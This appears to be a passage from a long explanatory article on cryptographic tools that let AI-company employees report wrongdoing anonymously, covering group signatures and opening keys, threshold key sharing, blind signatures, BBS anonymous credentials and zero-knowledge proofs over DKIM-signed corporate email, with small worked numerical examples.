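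The small numbers used before, p = 23 and g = 2, are enough to show how the encryption works. Suppose the opener's secret key is 6, which makes the public key 2⁶ mod 23 = 18, and the manager has recorded the number 9 as one tester's identity. The tester picks a random number, here 3, computes 2³ = 8 and 9·18³ mod 23 = 2, and puts the pair (8, 2) in the signature. To open it, the opener computes 8⁶ mod 23 = 13, then finds the number that gives 2 when multiplied by 13 modulo 23, which is 9. If the tester picks 7 for the next report, the pair is (13, 8), which looks unrelated but also opens to 9.

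*Short Group Signatures* (Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, 2004) uses a similar method of encryption. Each member's certificate is a pair of values, A and x, that satisfy A^(x+γ) = g₁, where g₁ is public and γ is the issuing key. There is no known practical way to create a new pair without γ. The signer encrypts A and proves in zero knowledge that they know the matching x. The signature contains three values for the encrypted A and six for the proof, totaling 1,533 bits, or 192 bytes.

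A signature is 192 bytes long whether the group has 40 members or 3,000. At that size, it is about as secure as 1,024-bit RSA, which is too weak today. Chator, Green and Tiwari's *SoK* assumes 256-bit values when comparing schemes, which would make the signature 288 bytes long. A Nostringer ring signature for all 3,000 staff is over 300 times as long as that.

Opening one of these signatures gives the value A rather than a name. To identify the signer, the opener has to look up A in a list that the issuer made when the members joined, so someone who steals the opening key also needs that list. If the example lab issued the certificates, it would already have the list.

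The encrypted identity also exposes old reports to a risk that ordinary ring signatures avoid. A large quantum computer could work out the 2004 scheme's opening key from the public key, then identify the author of every report the company had saved. Chator and colleagues list group signatures based on lattice mathematics, which should resist quantum computers. For a group of 3,000 members, one of these signatures would take up about 92 kilobytes.

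Some group signatures hide the signer even from an outsider with unlimited computing power, but they need longer secret keys. *Group Signatures*, by Chen and Pedersen, shows that each member's key must grow with the number of signatures the member may make and, more slowly, with the size of the group.

### What the security definitions cover

By the early 2000s, researchers had proposed many overlapping requirements for group signatures, few of them precise. In *Foundations of Group Signatures* (2003), Bellare, Micciancio and Warinschi replaced these with two definitions and showed that the earlier requirements follow from them.

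They call the first one full anonymity. In the lab example, the company has seized the secret keys of all 40 testers and can get the opener to open any report except the one it is trying to trace. The company chooses two testers and a text, and receives a signature on that text from one of the two, picked at random. The scheme is fully anonymous if no practical method lets the company guess the signer correctly noticeably more than half the time. Searching every tester's laptop would therefore not expose the reporter through the signature. Boneh and colleagues prove a weaker version, in which the attacker can't get other signatures opened, so their proof wouldn't cover a company that had won court orders to open several earlier reports.

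Full traceability means that no set of members can pool their secret keys to produce a valid signature that opens to nobody or to someone outside their set, even if they also have the opening key. This protects colleagues from being framed; five of the six London testers, for example, could not produce a signature that opens to the sixth.

Both definitions assume that the manager follows the rules. A dishonest opener could ignore the opening key and accuse an innocent tester. Bellare and colleagues suggest requiring the opener to publish evidence. The opener would recover both the identity and the random number used in the encryption, so that a judge could repeat the encryption and compare the results. In the small example, a judge who received the identity 9 and the random number 3 could recompute the pair (8, 2).

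A dishonest issuer can also enroll people who don't exist. If the example lab controlled admission, it could create a forty-first tester and send an inspectorate ten false alarms as that tester. The signatures would be valid, and the inspectors might start to ignore the real testers. In the basic 2004 scheme, the issuer also generates every member's secret key, so it could sign as a real tester. Boneh and colleagues sketch an addition meant to prevent this.

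### Whether anyone should be able to open a report

The main argument for opening is that complete anonymity also protects liars. Yu, Jie and Li (2025), in *Electronic Reporting Using SM2-Based Ring Signcryption*, worry that without tracing, malicious and false reports will multiply until nobody trusts the system. They designed a government complaints website on which officials can trace every report. Each report carries a ring signature and an encrypted copy of the signer's public key, so it works much like a group signature. Several supervisors share the opening key, and a minimum number of them must agree to use it.

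Opening would also help if someone at the example lab fabricated a report that lost the company a contract. A court could identify the signer and order them to pay. It could also clear the other 39 testers, which an ordinary ring signature would not allow.

The design by Yu and colleagues goes much further than this argument requires. The website hides the text of each report with a mask computed partly from the sender's identity, so the supervisors must trace a report before they can read it. They therefore learn who sent every report they read, including the honest ones. This might be acceptable for complaints about potholes, but a whistleblower at an AI company would be revealing their name to a committee of officials.

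The tracing may also fail to identify malicious senders, because the published verification procedure doesn't check that the encrypted public key belongs to the person who signed. A malicious sender could encrypt a colleague's key, and the supervisors would trace the report to the colleague. The colleague could then use a separate procedure to prove that they hadn't signed, but a proper group signature includes a zero-knowledge proof that prevents this misattribution.

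The uploaded package also leaves out a random value that the supervisors need to remove the encryption mask. Publishing the value would be worse, because the sender's name would then be the only part of the mask that wasn't public. Anyone could try each ring member's name until readable text appeared, revealing both the report and its author.

Procedures that let people prove they did not sign can also expose the person who did. Cheng and Guo propose a group signature whose members can prove this without the manager's help, but they acknowledge that members could combine these denials to narrow down who signed. If the example lab ordered all 40 testers to produce such a proof, everyone except the reporter could comply, and the lab would identify the reporter without needing an opening key.

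The argument against opening predates most of these designs. Rivest and colleagues rejected group signatures for their fictional cabinet leak because the Prime Minister might control the group manager. An AI reporter could easily be in the same position. If the reporter alleges that the example lab broke a treaty and that its government approved, an opener in that country might answer to that same government.

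Signers are still at risk when the opener is honest, because a court can order the opener to use the key, an employer can bribe one of the opener's staff, and a foreign intelligence service can break into the opener's computers. Whoever holds the key can identify the signer of every report ever signed under it, so a theft in 2035 could expose people who reported in 2026. Because opening a signature leaves no mark on it, they might never learn how the company found out.

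The threat of opening would deter some honest people as well as liars. In the earlier example, four of the ten staff reports that an inspectorate received were inaccurate. Suppose three of those were honest mistakes and one was a lie. A tester who is 80% sure of what they saw must trust officials to treat any error as an honest mistake. Some testers in this position will stay silent, including some who were right. The liar can avoid the threat by sending an unsigned tip, although it will carry less weight.

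Opening a signature is easiest to justify when a false report can do harm before anyone checks it, such as when a newspaper prints it and the company's shares collapse. An inspectorate would normally investigate before acting, so a false report would mostly waste its time. If the signatures allowed it to recognise a repeat sender, the inspectorate could also refuse further reports from that sender without learning who it is. For reports to an inspectorate, the benefit of an opening key therefore looks small compared with the risk of keeping one.

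### Dividing the opening key, or doing without one

If a government requires an opener, it should at least keep the opening key away from the employer. Bellare and colleagues describe groups in which one manager holds the issuing key and another holds the opening key. The example lab could then certify its own testers, while an inspectorate held the key that identifies them. The company couldn't open a report by itself, but a single hack of the inspectorate or a single court order against it could still expose everyone.

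Splitting the opening key makes such a failure less likely. Chaum and van Heyst asked whether a subset of the members, such as a majority, could identify a signer together, and Chen and Pedersen showed how any chosen number of members could do it. With a majority rule, 21 of the 40 testers could expose the reporter. The company could order 21 of its own employees to take part, so it would be better to split the key among outside bodies, which would be harder to pressure.

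Suppose an inspectorate, a court and a press freedom organisation share the opening key from the small example, so that any two of them together can open a signature. Their shares are 10, 3 and 7, the values of a randomly chosen line, 6 + 4x modulo 11, at x = 1, 2 and 3. The line's value at x = 0 is the secret key, 6. Any two shares are enough to work out the line and therefore the key, but one share alone reveals nothing about the key.

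To open the pair (8, 2), the inspectorate computes 8¹⁰ mod 23 = 3 and the court computes 8³ mod 23 = 6. They square the first result and divide by the second, modulo 23, which gives 13. The single opener found the same number earlier, so the identity is again 9. Neither body has learned the key or the other's share, so they need each other again for the next report. Yu and colleagues use this method for their supervisors, who also create the key jointly so that nobody holds the whole key even at the start.

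If each of the three bodies independently had a 5% chance of being compromised over the life of the key, the chance of losing two or more shares would be about 0.7%. In practice, the risks would not be independent. All three might run the same software with the same flaw, and if they were in the same country, one new law could compel them all. Placing them in countries with opposing interests would help, but it would also make it harder to open a report when there was a good reason.

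The remaining option is to have no opener. *Direct anonymous attestation* does this for the security chips in personal computers. A chip can use it to prove that it is genuine and vouch for the computer's software without revealing which chip it is. It works like a group signature without the encrypted identity, and manufacturers have put it into millions of chips. According to Chator and colleagues, the original scheme allowed a chip's key to be revoked only if someone had extracted and published it.

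In direct anonymous attestation, the method verifiers use to recognise a published key can also expose a reporter. Each signature contains a base and a tag, which is the base raised to the power of the signer's secret key. If the key is 7 and the base is 3, the tag is 3⁷ mod 23 = 2. Anyone who later obtains the key can repeat the calculation and see that it made the signature. If the example lab found the key on a tester's laptop, it could check the key against every report it had saved. The same search would not identify the signer of a fully anonymous group signature. A reporter who used direct anonymous attestation would need to keep the key off company equipment and destroy it when they no longer needed it.

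These are the people who could identify a reporter at the example lab from the signature, leaving aside the contents of the report and the computer that sent it:

| Arrangement | Who could identify the reporter |
|---|---|
| The company admits members and holds the opening key | The company, whenever it likes |
| The company admits members and an inspectorate holds the opening key | The inspectorate, using the company's member list, or anyone who obtains both |
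| Three outside bodies share the opening key | Any two of them, using the member list |
| The design by Yu and colleagues | The minimum number of supervisors, who must do so to read the report |
| Direct anonymous attestation | Anyone who obtains the reporter's secret key |
| Ordinary ring signature | Nobody, even with every member's secret key |

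## Anonymous credentials for employer and role

An anonymous credential is a signed list of facts about a person. The holder can prove some of the facts while hiding the others, and the proof doesn't reveal whose credential it came from. The example lab could give each employee a credential that lists their employer, team and office. A tester could use that one credential to prove to a journalist that they work at the lab, and to an inspectorate that they test models for dangerous capabilities. With group signatures, the tester would have to join a separate group for each statement. Most anonymous credentials also have no opening key, so no official can identify the holder from a proof.

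### Blind signatures

David Chaum invented the first ingredient, the *blind signature*, in the early 1980s. It is a digital signature on a message that the signer can't see. Making one is like signing the outside of a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the letter inside.

Suppose the example lab wants to give an employee an anonymous token that proves employment. The lab has an RSA public key, n and e, and a secret key, d. They proceed as follows:

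1. The employee picks a random serial number m and a random mask r, and sends the lab m·rᵉ mod n.
2. The lab checks that the sender is an employee, then signs what it received. The result is mᵈ·r mod n.
3. The employee divides by r. This leaves mᵈ, which is the lab's ordinary signature on m.

In a small example, n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7. The employee picks the serial number 5 and the mask 2, and sends 5·2³ mod 33 = 7. The lab returns 7⁷ mod 33 = 28, and the employee divides it by the mask to get 14. Anyone can check the token (5, 14), because 14³ mod 33 = 5. The lab saw only 7 and 28. An employee with the serial number 13 and the mask 4 would also have sent 7, so the lab can't tell which of the two tokens it signed, however much computing power it has. Real systems sign a hash of the serial number, because otherwise anyone could multiply two tokens to make a third.

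To use the token, the employee hands over the serial number and the signature. The verifier checks the signature and records the serial number, so nobody can use the token again. The cryptographer Matthew Green compares this to a wristband from the door of a club, which shows the bartender that the wearer is old enough to drink but not who they are. In *Anonymous credentials*, Green (2026) explains that a standard called Privacy Pass uses such tokens to show websites that a visitor is probably not a bot. Apple, Google and Cloudflare have deployed it, and billions of people probably use it without knowing.

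Chator and colleagues consider Chaum's RSA version one of the best blind signatures still available. Several faster versions built on Schnorr signatures turned out to be unsafe when the signer serves many people at once. In one attack, a user who opened 256 signing sessions at the same time could forge an extra signature within seconds.

A wristband carries only one fact, which makes it less useful to a whistleblower than to a drinker. The example lab would need separate signing keys for "employee", "tester" and "tester in London". With 30 teams and 10 offices, it would need 341 keys to cover the whole company, each team, each office and each team-office combination. Employees would have to collect the right tokens before they knew what they might want to report.

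Each token also works only once. An employee who runs out has to ask the lab for another, and the lab will see who asked and when. Green warns that an issuer and a website could compare timestamps to link a token's issuance to its use. Cloudflare handles hundreds of thousands of transactions per second, so many users make requests at about the same time. At the example lab, however, only one person might request a token on the afternoon before a report appears.

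A plain token isn't tied to the report either, so anyone who intercepts it before the verifier records it could attach it to a different text. The employee can fix this by using a fresh public key as the serial number and signing the report with the matching secret key. A company that gave every new employee ten such tokens on their first day would have a simple and fairly safe system for proving employment, but not roles.

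### Showing a credential without handing it over

In 2001 Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya published the first practical system that let a holder use one credential any number of times without anyone being able to link the uses. The holder keeps the issuer's signature on the credential secret and gives a zero-knowledge proof that they have it.

In principle this works with any digital signature, but in 2001 the proof was far too slow for most of them. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya therefore designed signatures with equations simple enough for proofs like Schnorr's. In a 2004 paper they pointed out that the group signature published that year by Boneh, Boyen and Shacham contained another suitable signature, now known as BBS. BBS is the leading candidate for a standard.

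In the group signature, a member's certificate was a pair of values that only someone with the issuing key γ could create. BBS adds a list of facts, or *attributes*, to the same equation. Each attribute is a number, m₁, m₂ and so on, usually made by hashing a word such as "London". Each also has its own public base, h₁, h₂ and so on. The signature is a pair (A, e) that satisfies

A^(γ+e) = g · h₁^m₁ · h₂^m₂ · … · hₗ^mₗ

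Here g is another public base and e is a random number the issuer picks for this credential. If C is the right-hand side, the issuer computes A = C^(1/(γ+e)), which nobody can practically do without γ.

The example lab, or some other issuer, would create a tester's credential in four steps:

1. The tester picks a random secret, m₁, and sends the issuer h₁^m₁ with a zero-knowledge proof that they know m₁. The issuer can't practically work out m₁ from this.
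2. The issuer checks who the tester is and what they do, and fills in the other attributes: m₂ for the employer, m₃ for the team, m₄ for the office and m₅ for the expiry date.
3. The issuer picks e, computes A and sends both to the tester.
4. The tester checks the equation and stores the credential.

The issuer therefore knows the tester's name and everything in the credential except the secret m₁. *Blind BBS Signatures* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2026) specifies how an issuer can sign values it doesn't see. Someone who copies A and e from the issuer's database can't use the credential without m₁.

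Later, perhaps months later, the tester attaches a proof to a report:

1. They pick a fresh random number r and compute Ā = A^r and B̄ = (C·A^−e)^r.
2. They reveal the attributes they want to prove, such as the employer.
3. They prove in zero knowledge that they know r, e and the hidden attributes, and that these fit the equation B̄ = C^r·Ā^−e. They hash the report into this proof.

The verifier checks the proof and then checks that B̄ = Ā^γ. This holds for a genuine credential because A^(γ+e) = C, so A^γ = C·A^−e. BBS uses elliptic curves with a function called a *pairing*, which lets anyone with the issuer's public key check that B̄ = Ā^γ without learning γ.

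### Why the issuer can't recognise its own signature

An example with the same small numbers, p = 23 and exponents modulo 11, shows why the issuer and the verifier can't match a proof to a credential. Let γ = 4, g = 2, h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 13. To keep the arithmetic short, the credential has only two attributes, the tester's secret, 6, and a code for the employer, 2. Then C = 2·3⁶·13² mod 23 = 3. The issuer picks e = 3 and needs an A for which A^(γ+e) = A⁷ = 3 mod 23. This gives A = 6, so the credential (A, e) is (6, 3).

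For one report the tester picks r = 2, and the values in the proof are Ā = 6² mod 23 = 13 and B̄ = 18. For the next report they pick r = 5 and get 2 and 16. In both cases the second number is the first raised to the power 4, as the verifier requires. (Numbers this small have no useful pairing, so the check here has to use γ directly.)

Suppose the lab issued the credential, kept a copy of every A, and obtained the report from the verifier. It tries to match 13 and 18 to a credential. The tester's A was 6, but a colleague whose A was 9 would have produced 13 by picking r = 8, and the second number would again have been 13⁴ mod 23 = 18. Every credential the lab has issued fits these two numbers for exactly one value of r, and the tester picked r at random. The zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing more, so the lab's records don't help it identify the tester.

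The draft standard, *The BBS Signature Scheme* (Looker, Kalos and colleagues, 2026), states that this protection holds even if the issuer and several verifiers pool everything they have. A large quantum computer could find γ and forge new credentials, but it couldn't identify who wrote an old report. In this respect, BBS is better for whistleblowers than the 2004 group signature it came from, in which every signature contains the signer's encrypted identity.

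However, the mathematics protects only the proof. The draft warns that verifiers can still link reports through the attributes a holder reveals, the number of attributes in the credential, and the *header*, a piece of text that the issuer chooses and the holder must always show. The header is meant for harmless information such as the name of the application. If the example lab put a different header in each tester's credential, it could tell which tester sent each report. Testers could detect this by comparing headers, and a well-designed program would refuse any header that the issuer hadn't published in advance.

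The anonymity set also includes only people who have credentials. If 25 of the 40 testers have collected theirs, a proof that the whistleblower is a tester leaves 25 candidates. An issuer that wanted to protect whistleblowers would give credentials to all staff automatically, preferably for a routine purpose such as gym discounts, so that having one would not suggest an intention to report anything.

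### Sizes, speed and the state of the standard

On the elliptic curve that the draft uses, a BBS signature consists of a 48-byte point and a 32-byte number, for a total of 80 bytes however many attributes it covers. For years most software used a longer variant, BBS+, because nobody had a correct proof that the original was secure. *Revisiting BBS Signatures* (Tessaro and Zhu, 2023) provided one, which made it possible to use the original and save 32 bytes per signature.

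They also designed a shorter proof for showing a credential, with two points and k + 3 numbers when the holder hides k attributes. The proof is 320 bytes for a tester who reveals only the employer and hides the other four attributes. They later acknowledged that the proof relies on a less standard assumption when the holder reveals some attributes and hides others, as a whistleblower would. The draft standard uses an older design that Tessaro and Zhu adapted to BBS. It takes 400 bytes in the same case, less than 1/200 the size of a Nostringer ring signature for 3,000 staff.

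The proofs are fast enough for practical use. According to *BBS+ signatures*, checking a signature takes two pairings, computed together, and a few faster operations. A laptop with a good library computes a pairing in about a millisecond, so making or checking a proof should take a few milliseconds.

Cryptographers are still working out exactly how hard BBS is to forge. Chairattana-Apirom and Tessaro (2025) discuss an attack on the assumption behind it. The attack gets easier in proportion to the square root of the number of credentials the issuer signs. For the example lab's 3,000 credentials, it would be about 55 times easier than for one, but it would still take roughly 2¹²² steps, which is far too many to be feasible.

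BBS has been close to becoming a standard for some time. The draft belongs to a research group attached to the IETF, the body that standardises much of the internet. In July 2026 the group's chairs, Sullivan, Melnikov and Smyshlyaev, listed it in *Crypto Forum Research Group Research Group Status* as an active draft that had not reached the last call for comments. The mailing list of the IETF (2026) shows a newer version, draft 13, on 13 October. When the group finishes, it will publish an informational document rather than a formal internet standard. In April the web standards body W3C (2026) published a near-final draft on using BBS in its own credential format. A company could build a system on BBS today, but details may change.

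### Using credentials that companies already issue

The bigger obstacle is that hardly any employer issues BBS credentials. A company would have to install new software and manage a new kind of key, and the main effect might be to help its staff report it. But many companies sign statements about their staff in ordinary formats, so researchers have tried to build anonymous proofs on top of those.

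Some of these formats already offer *selective disclosure*, meaning that the holder can reveal some facts and hide others, but this does not make the holder anonymous. The issuer usually hashes each fact together with a random number and signs the list of hashes. An employee can then reveal "employer: example lab" and its random number, and the verifier checks that they match one of the hashes. The name stays hidden, but the signature and the list of hashes are the same every time the employee uses the credential. If the lab obtained the report, it could look up the signature in its records and identify the reporter.

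The European Union's digital identity wallet has this problem. According to Cloudflare's *Policy, privacy and post-quantum* (2025), the wallet's designers planned to limit the damage with short-lived credentials and rules against collusion. *libZK* (Frigo, shelat and colleagues, 2026) quotes the wallet's own technical framework as saying that only zero-knowledge proofs would prevent issuers from linking credentials to their use.

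The alternative is to keep the ordinary signature secret and prove in zero knowledge that it is valid. The proof has to cover every step a normal verifier performs: hashing the document, checking the signature, finding the right field and reading its value. General-purpose proof systems can turn these steps into a very long list of small equations. BBS is so fast because it needs only a few equations.

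*Cinderella* (2016), by Antoine Delignat-Lavaud, Cédric Fournet, Markulf Kohlweiss and Bryan Parno, did this for X.509 certificates, which websites use to prove their identity and many companies put on staff laptops and smart cards. The proof was a few hundred bytes long and a verifier could check it in about a hundredth of a second, but making it took minutes. That would be too slow for a daily website login, but acceptable for someone who expects to send one report in their career.

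A certificate isn't secret, since the IT department usually has a copy of every one. If the proof showed only that someone knows a valid staff certificate, an IT worker could pass as anyone on the staff. So the holder also has to prove that they control the matching secret key, which may be stored on a company smart card or a laptop that the company monitors.

Microsoft's Crescent, which Christian Paquin, Guru-Vamsi Policharla and Greg Zaverucha described in 2024, has the holder make one slow proof when they receive the credential. At each use, they disguise that proof with fresh random numbers and add a short proof about the facts they want to show, which takes tens of milliseconds. Crescent accepts mobile driving licences and JSON Web Tokens, a common format for signed statements about an account. In one demonstration, which is very close to what a whistleblower needs, an employee claims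 a benefit by using a token signed by their employer to prove that they work there, without revealing who they are.

Cinderella and Crescent depend on public parameters created from secret random numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. If the example lab created the parameters, it could send an inspectorate many false reports from imaginary employees. Several independent organisations can create the parameters jointly, so that forging a proof would require all of them to cheat.

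Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat's *Anonymous credentials from ECDSA* (2024) avoids such parameters. Its proof system is designed around the arithmetic of ECDSA, one of the most widely used signature methods and one that government-issued digital identity documents commonly rely on. The system can prove knowledge of a valid ECDSA signature in 60 milliseconds, and a fact from a complete mobile identity document in 1.2 seconds on a phone.

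This is the only one of the three systems in wide use. Mohnblatt says that the age check Google added to its Wallet app in 2025 uses it, and slides from a November 2025 IETF meeting mention the dating app Bumble as a user. Google's software library for it, *Longfellow ZK*, also supports JSON Web Tokens, so it could in principle work with statements that employers sign. Two panels of experts were reviewing its security in September 2025. In October 2026 the IETF's research group was debating whether to adopt it as a project.

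| System | What the holder starts with | Time to make a proof |
|---|---|---|
| BBS | A new kind of credential | A few milliseconds |
| Cinderella | An X.509 certificate | Minutes |
| Crescent | A JSON Web Token or mobile driving licence | Tens of milliseconds, after one slow proof per credential |
| Frigo and shelat | An ECDSA-signed identity document | 1.2 seconds on a phone |

The teams behind BBS and Longfellow disagree about what companies should deploy. Longfellow's slides for the July 2026 IETF meeting say that "Deploying (new) ECC crypto in 2026 is not responsible", because quantum computers could break elliptic-curve cryptography (ECC). The slides also rule out BBS because it doesn't work with existing credentials or with the security chips in phones. These chips can hold a secret key that nobody can copy, so a thief can't clone a stolen credential. *BBS Core, Pseudonyms & Blind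 BBS* (Bernstein, Kalos and colleagues, 2026), presented at the same meeting, describes an extension that ties a BBS credential to a device.

The quantum argument is weaker for whistleblowers than for governments planning an identity system to last for decades. BBS would keep past whistleblowers anonymous even against a quantum computer, and an inspectorate could stop accepting BBS proofs once forgery became realistic. Someone checking a 2026 report in 2045 would need other evidence that the proof was made before forgery became realistic, such as its hash printed in a newspaper at the time. Frigo and shelat's system has the same problem while issuers sign with ECDSA, because a quantum computer could forge those signatures too.

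Fully quantum-resistant credentials are possible, but their proofs are larger. Cloudflare's 2023 prototype took 660 milliseconds to make a 112-kilobyte proof. That time and size matter to a company handling millions of requests, but a whistleblower would hardly notice them. The more important advantage of Longfellow and Crescent is that they support existing formats, since an employer is unlikely to adopt BBS just to make whistleblowing easier.

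### Choosing how much to reveal

Suppose all 3,000 staff have a BBS credential like the tester's, with an employer, team, office and expiry date. As before, proving the employer leaves 3,000 candidates, proving the testing team leaves 40, and proving the London testing team leaves 6. The reporter can't take back what a proof reveals, so it makes sense to start with the broadest claim that will get the report read. If the inspectorate asks for more, the reporter can use the same credential to prove the team in a second message.

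The expiry date could identify the reporter. If each credential expires exactly a year after its issue, and the lab issues them evenly over 250 working days, about 12 of the 3,000 staff share any given expiry date. Among the 40 testers, there is an 86% chance that nobody else has the reporter's date, so a reporter who revealed both the team and the exact date would probably be identifiable.

The reporter needs to prove only that the credential hasn't expired, which they can do with a *range proof*. Suppose the credential stores the expiry date as day 900, counted from some fixed date, and today is day 720. The difference is 180, or 10110100 in binary. The reporter commits to each binary digit separately, proves that each is either 0 or 1, and proves that together they represent the hidden expiry date minus today's date. If the credential had expired, the difference would be negative. In BBS's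 arithmetic, a small negative number becomes an enormous positive one, which doesn't fit in the dozen or so binary digits the verifier allows.

The verifier learns that the credential is valid and nothing else about the date. *Interactive Sigma Proofs* (Yun, 2026), a draft standard for the underlying mathematics, includes range proofs among its examples. *JWP-BBS* (Bormann, 2026) proposes a format for attaching such extra proofs to a BBS credential. An issuer could reduce the problem by giving every credential the same expiry date, such as the last day of the quarter.

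A whistleblower can also prove a range instead of an exact seniority or security clearance. If the lab has five clearance levels and only 12 people hold the highest, one of them could prove "level 3 or above" and hide among several hundred people.

An either-or statement does the same for facts that have no natural order. Suppose the lab has 60 security staff as well as its 40 testers. A tester could prove "I am on the testing team or the security team", which leaves 100 candidates instead of 40. As in git-ring, the tester combines a real proof for "testing" with a fake one for "security", and the verifier can't tell which is real.

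When a whistleblower proves membership in one of several groups, the verifier should give the claim only as much weight as the least informed group deserves. Proof of being a "tester or security engineer" is valuable if both teams see the results of dangerous-capability tests. Proof of being a "tester or receptionist" is worth little more than proof of being a receptionist, because a receptionist with a grudge could also produce it.

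### What a role tells a verifier

Anonymous credentials help only if the attributes they prove are informative, and a person's employer alone is weak evidence of what they know. The "Pacing the Frontier" signatories included recruiters, account executives and a content producer, none of whom would normally see the results of a safety test. A proof of employment from any of them would look the same as one from a lead researcher.

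Job titles may not help much either. On akrolsmir's copy of the list, more than 200 of the 867 named signatories give their title as "Member of Technical Staff", and most of those don't name a team. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the title covers people who train models, build mobile apps or design hardware. A few signatories name teams such as Preparedness at OpenAI or Frontier Risk Evals at Meta. A credential that copied job titles from the personnel database would protect its holder well, but an inspectorate would learn almost nothing from it.

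A credential that names the reporter's team is more informative, because it shows what kind of work they do. But companies reorganise often, and an outsider may not know that last year's "red team" is this year's "model assurance". An inspectorate would need a current description of each team, ideally from someone other than the company. The company could also deliberately undermine the credential by putting 500 people on the "testing team", or by splitting the team into groups of three so that nobody would dare reveal which one they were in.

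Proof of access to a system is often more relevant to the verifier than proof of role. If a report says that the lab hid a test result, the verifier mainly needs to know whether the reporter could have seen it. Suppose the lab's 40 testers can open the database of test results, along with 20 engineers and 10 managers. Proving "I have access to the test database" leaves 70 candidates, compared with 40 for "I am a tester", but it is better evidence for this report. It doesn't show that the reporter looked at the result or understood it, and a tester may be better at interpreting what they saw.

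These are the candidates each claim would leave at the example lab, if 1,800 of its staff had the title "Member of Technical Staff":

| Claim | Candidates | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | 3,000 | The reporter works at the lab, possibly in sales |
| Title: Member of Technical Staff | 1,800 | The reporter probably has a technical job |
| Testing or security team | 100 | The reporter works on one of two relevant teams |
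| Access to the test database | 70 | The reporter could have looked up the results |
| Testing team | 40 | The reporter does the work that the report describes |
| Testing team in London | 6 | The reporter may have first-hand knowledge of tests run there |

The best claim to prove depends on what the report itself reveals. In the earlier example, a reporter described a test result that only nine people had seen. Suppose seven were testers, two were managers, and all nine had access to the database. The lab will suspect those nine whatever the reporter proves. Proving access doesn't rule out any of them, but proving "tester" clears the two managers. If only two of the testers work in London, proving that office as well leaves two suspects. A reporter who can guess whom the lab will suspect should choose a claim that is true of all those people. The guess may be wrong, because the lab has the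 database's access logs and the reporter usually doesn't.

Access is harder to certify than employment because it changes more often. An engineer might get access to the test database for a two-week project and then lose it, while their credential still lists it until the credential expires. Proof of employment can also go out of date. If 10% of the lab's staff leave each year and their credentials last for a year, about 150 former employees will hold valid credentials at any time, unless the issuer revokes them. Three-month credentials would cut that to about 37.

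Credentials with shorter lives must be renewed more often, and each renewal gives the issuer another chance to change the attributes. If a lab begins to distrust a tester, the tester's next credential might list only their employer. Former employees can also be good witnesses, since they may know what happened and have less to lose. An inspectorate could therefore ask issuers to also certify past roles, such as "worked on the testing team during 2026". That claim would always remain true, and its anonymity set would include everyone who worked on the team that year.

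## Zero-knowledge proofs over signed corporate email

Hardly any employer issues anonymous credentials, but almost every company's mail server automatically signs its email. An employee of the example lab therefore probably already has hundreds of messages with the company's digital signature. With a zero-knowledge proof, the employee can show that they have such a message while hiding who wrote it, who received it and nearly everything in it. The lab doesn't have to install anything or agree to take part.

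The main software for these proofs comes from ZK Email, an open-source project that works mostly on cryptocurrency applications. ZK Email (2022) introduced the idea and suggested whistleblowing as one use. For example, an insider could prove that they receive mail at a US National Security Agency address, without revealing which address.

### What the mail server signs

The signatures follow the DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) standard, which helps receiving servers spot mail with a forged sender. The major providers have signed their outgoing mail consistently since about 2017.

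When someone at the lab sends an email, the outgoing server hashes the body and puts that hash into a new header field. It then hashes this field together with other headers, such as the sender, recipient, subject and date, and signs the second hash, usually with RSA. The signature covers the body only through its hash, which is enough because changing one letter of the body would change the hash.

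ZK Email's *Frequently Asked Questions* includes the signed headers of a test message from a Gmail account in March 2023. Its signature field has these main entries:

| Entry | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| a | rsa-sha256 | The signature and hash methods |
| d | gmail.com | The domain that vouches for the message |
| s | 20210112 | The *selector*, a label for one of the domain's keys |
| t | 1679637743 | The time of signing, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
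| h | to, subject, message-id, date, from and others | The headers that the signature covers |
| bh | 44 characters | The hash of the body |
| b | Empty | The place where the server will put the signature |

The domain's owner publishes the matching public key in the DNS, the internet's directory of domain names. This message's key is at 20210112._domainkey.gmail.com. The lab would publish its keys under its own domain in the same way.

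A DKIM signature authenticates the sending domain but not the individual sender. It shows that the lab's server accepted the message for sending, but whether one user can send as another depends on the server's own login checks. Servers also differ in which fields they sign. ZK Email found that Hotmail did not sign the recipient field and Outlook did not sign the timestamp, and that signatures never cover blind-copy recipients.

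With the small RSA key from the blind signature example (n = 33, e = 3, d = 7), if an email's headers hash to 5, the server's signature is 5⁷ mod 33 = 14. Anyone with the signature can check that 14³ mod 33 = 5. To confirm that the signature matches the email, a journalist would ordinarily need both the signature and the full headers, including the sender's name. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the check succeeds without revealing either.

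### Following one email through a proof

Suppose a tester at the example lab has sent an email from their work address to a personal account and saved the raw file, with all its headers. ZK Email's software processes the file as follows:

1. Hash the signed headers with SHA-256.
2. Check the RSA signature against this hash and the lab's public key.
3. Find the body hash in the headers.
4. Hash the body and check that the two body hashes match.
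5. Compare the sender line with a pattern and copy out the domain, examplelab.com.
6. Make a zero-knowledge proof that all these steps succeeded, and publish it with the public key, the pattern and the domain.

In 2026, Londhe, Gupta and colleagues, in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Generalized Regular Expression Matching for Anonymized Email Verification*, stated exactly what such a proof shows. The public part consists of the mail server's public key pk, a pattern P and the revealed text m\*. The secret part consists of the email m and its signature σ. The prover shows that they know an m and a σ for which

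Verify(pk, m, σ) = 1 and m\* = match(m, P)

The first condition covers steps 1 to 4, and the second covers step 5. The paper proves that nobody can forge such a proof without breaking either RSA signatures or the proof system. This result relies on the conjecture that the proof system stays secure against a forger who gets the lab's server to sign messages, which anyone who corresponds with the lab can do. Researchers have constructed artificial signature schemes for which this fails, but they know of no such problem with the RSA signatures that DKIM uses.

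The pattern has to match the whole sender line, because a search for "from: someone@examplelab.com" would also match a subject line where someone had typed that text. Mail software separates headers with a line break that users can't type into a field, so the pattern requires that break before "from:" and at the end of the line.

Parentheses in the pattern mark the text to reveal. In simplified form, `from: … <name@(domain)>` reveals only the domain, while `from: … <(name@domain)>` reveals the whole address. A whistleblower who used the wrong pattern would publish cryptographic proof of their name, so they should read the revealed text before sending anything.

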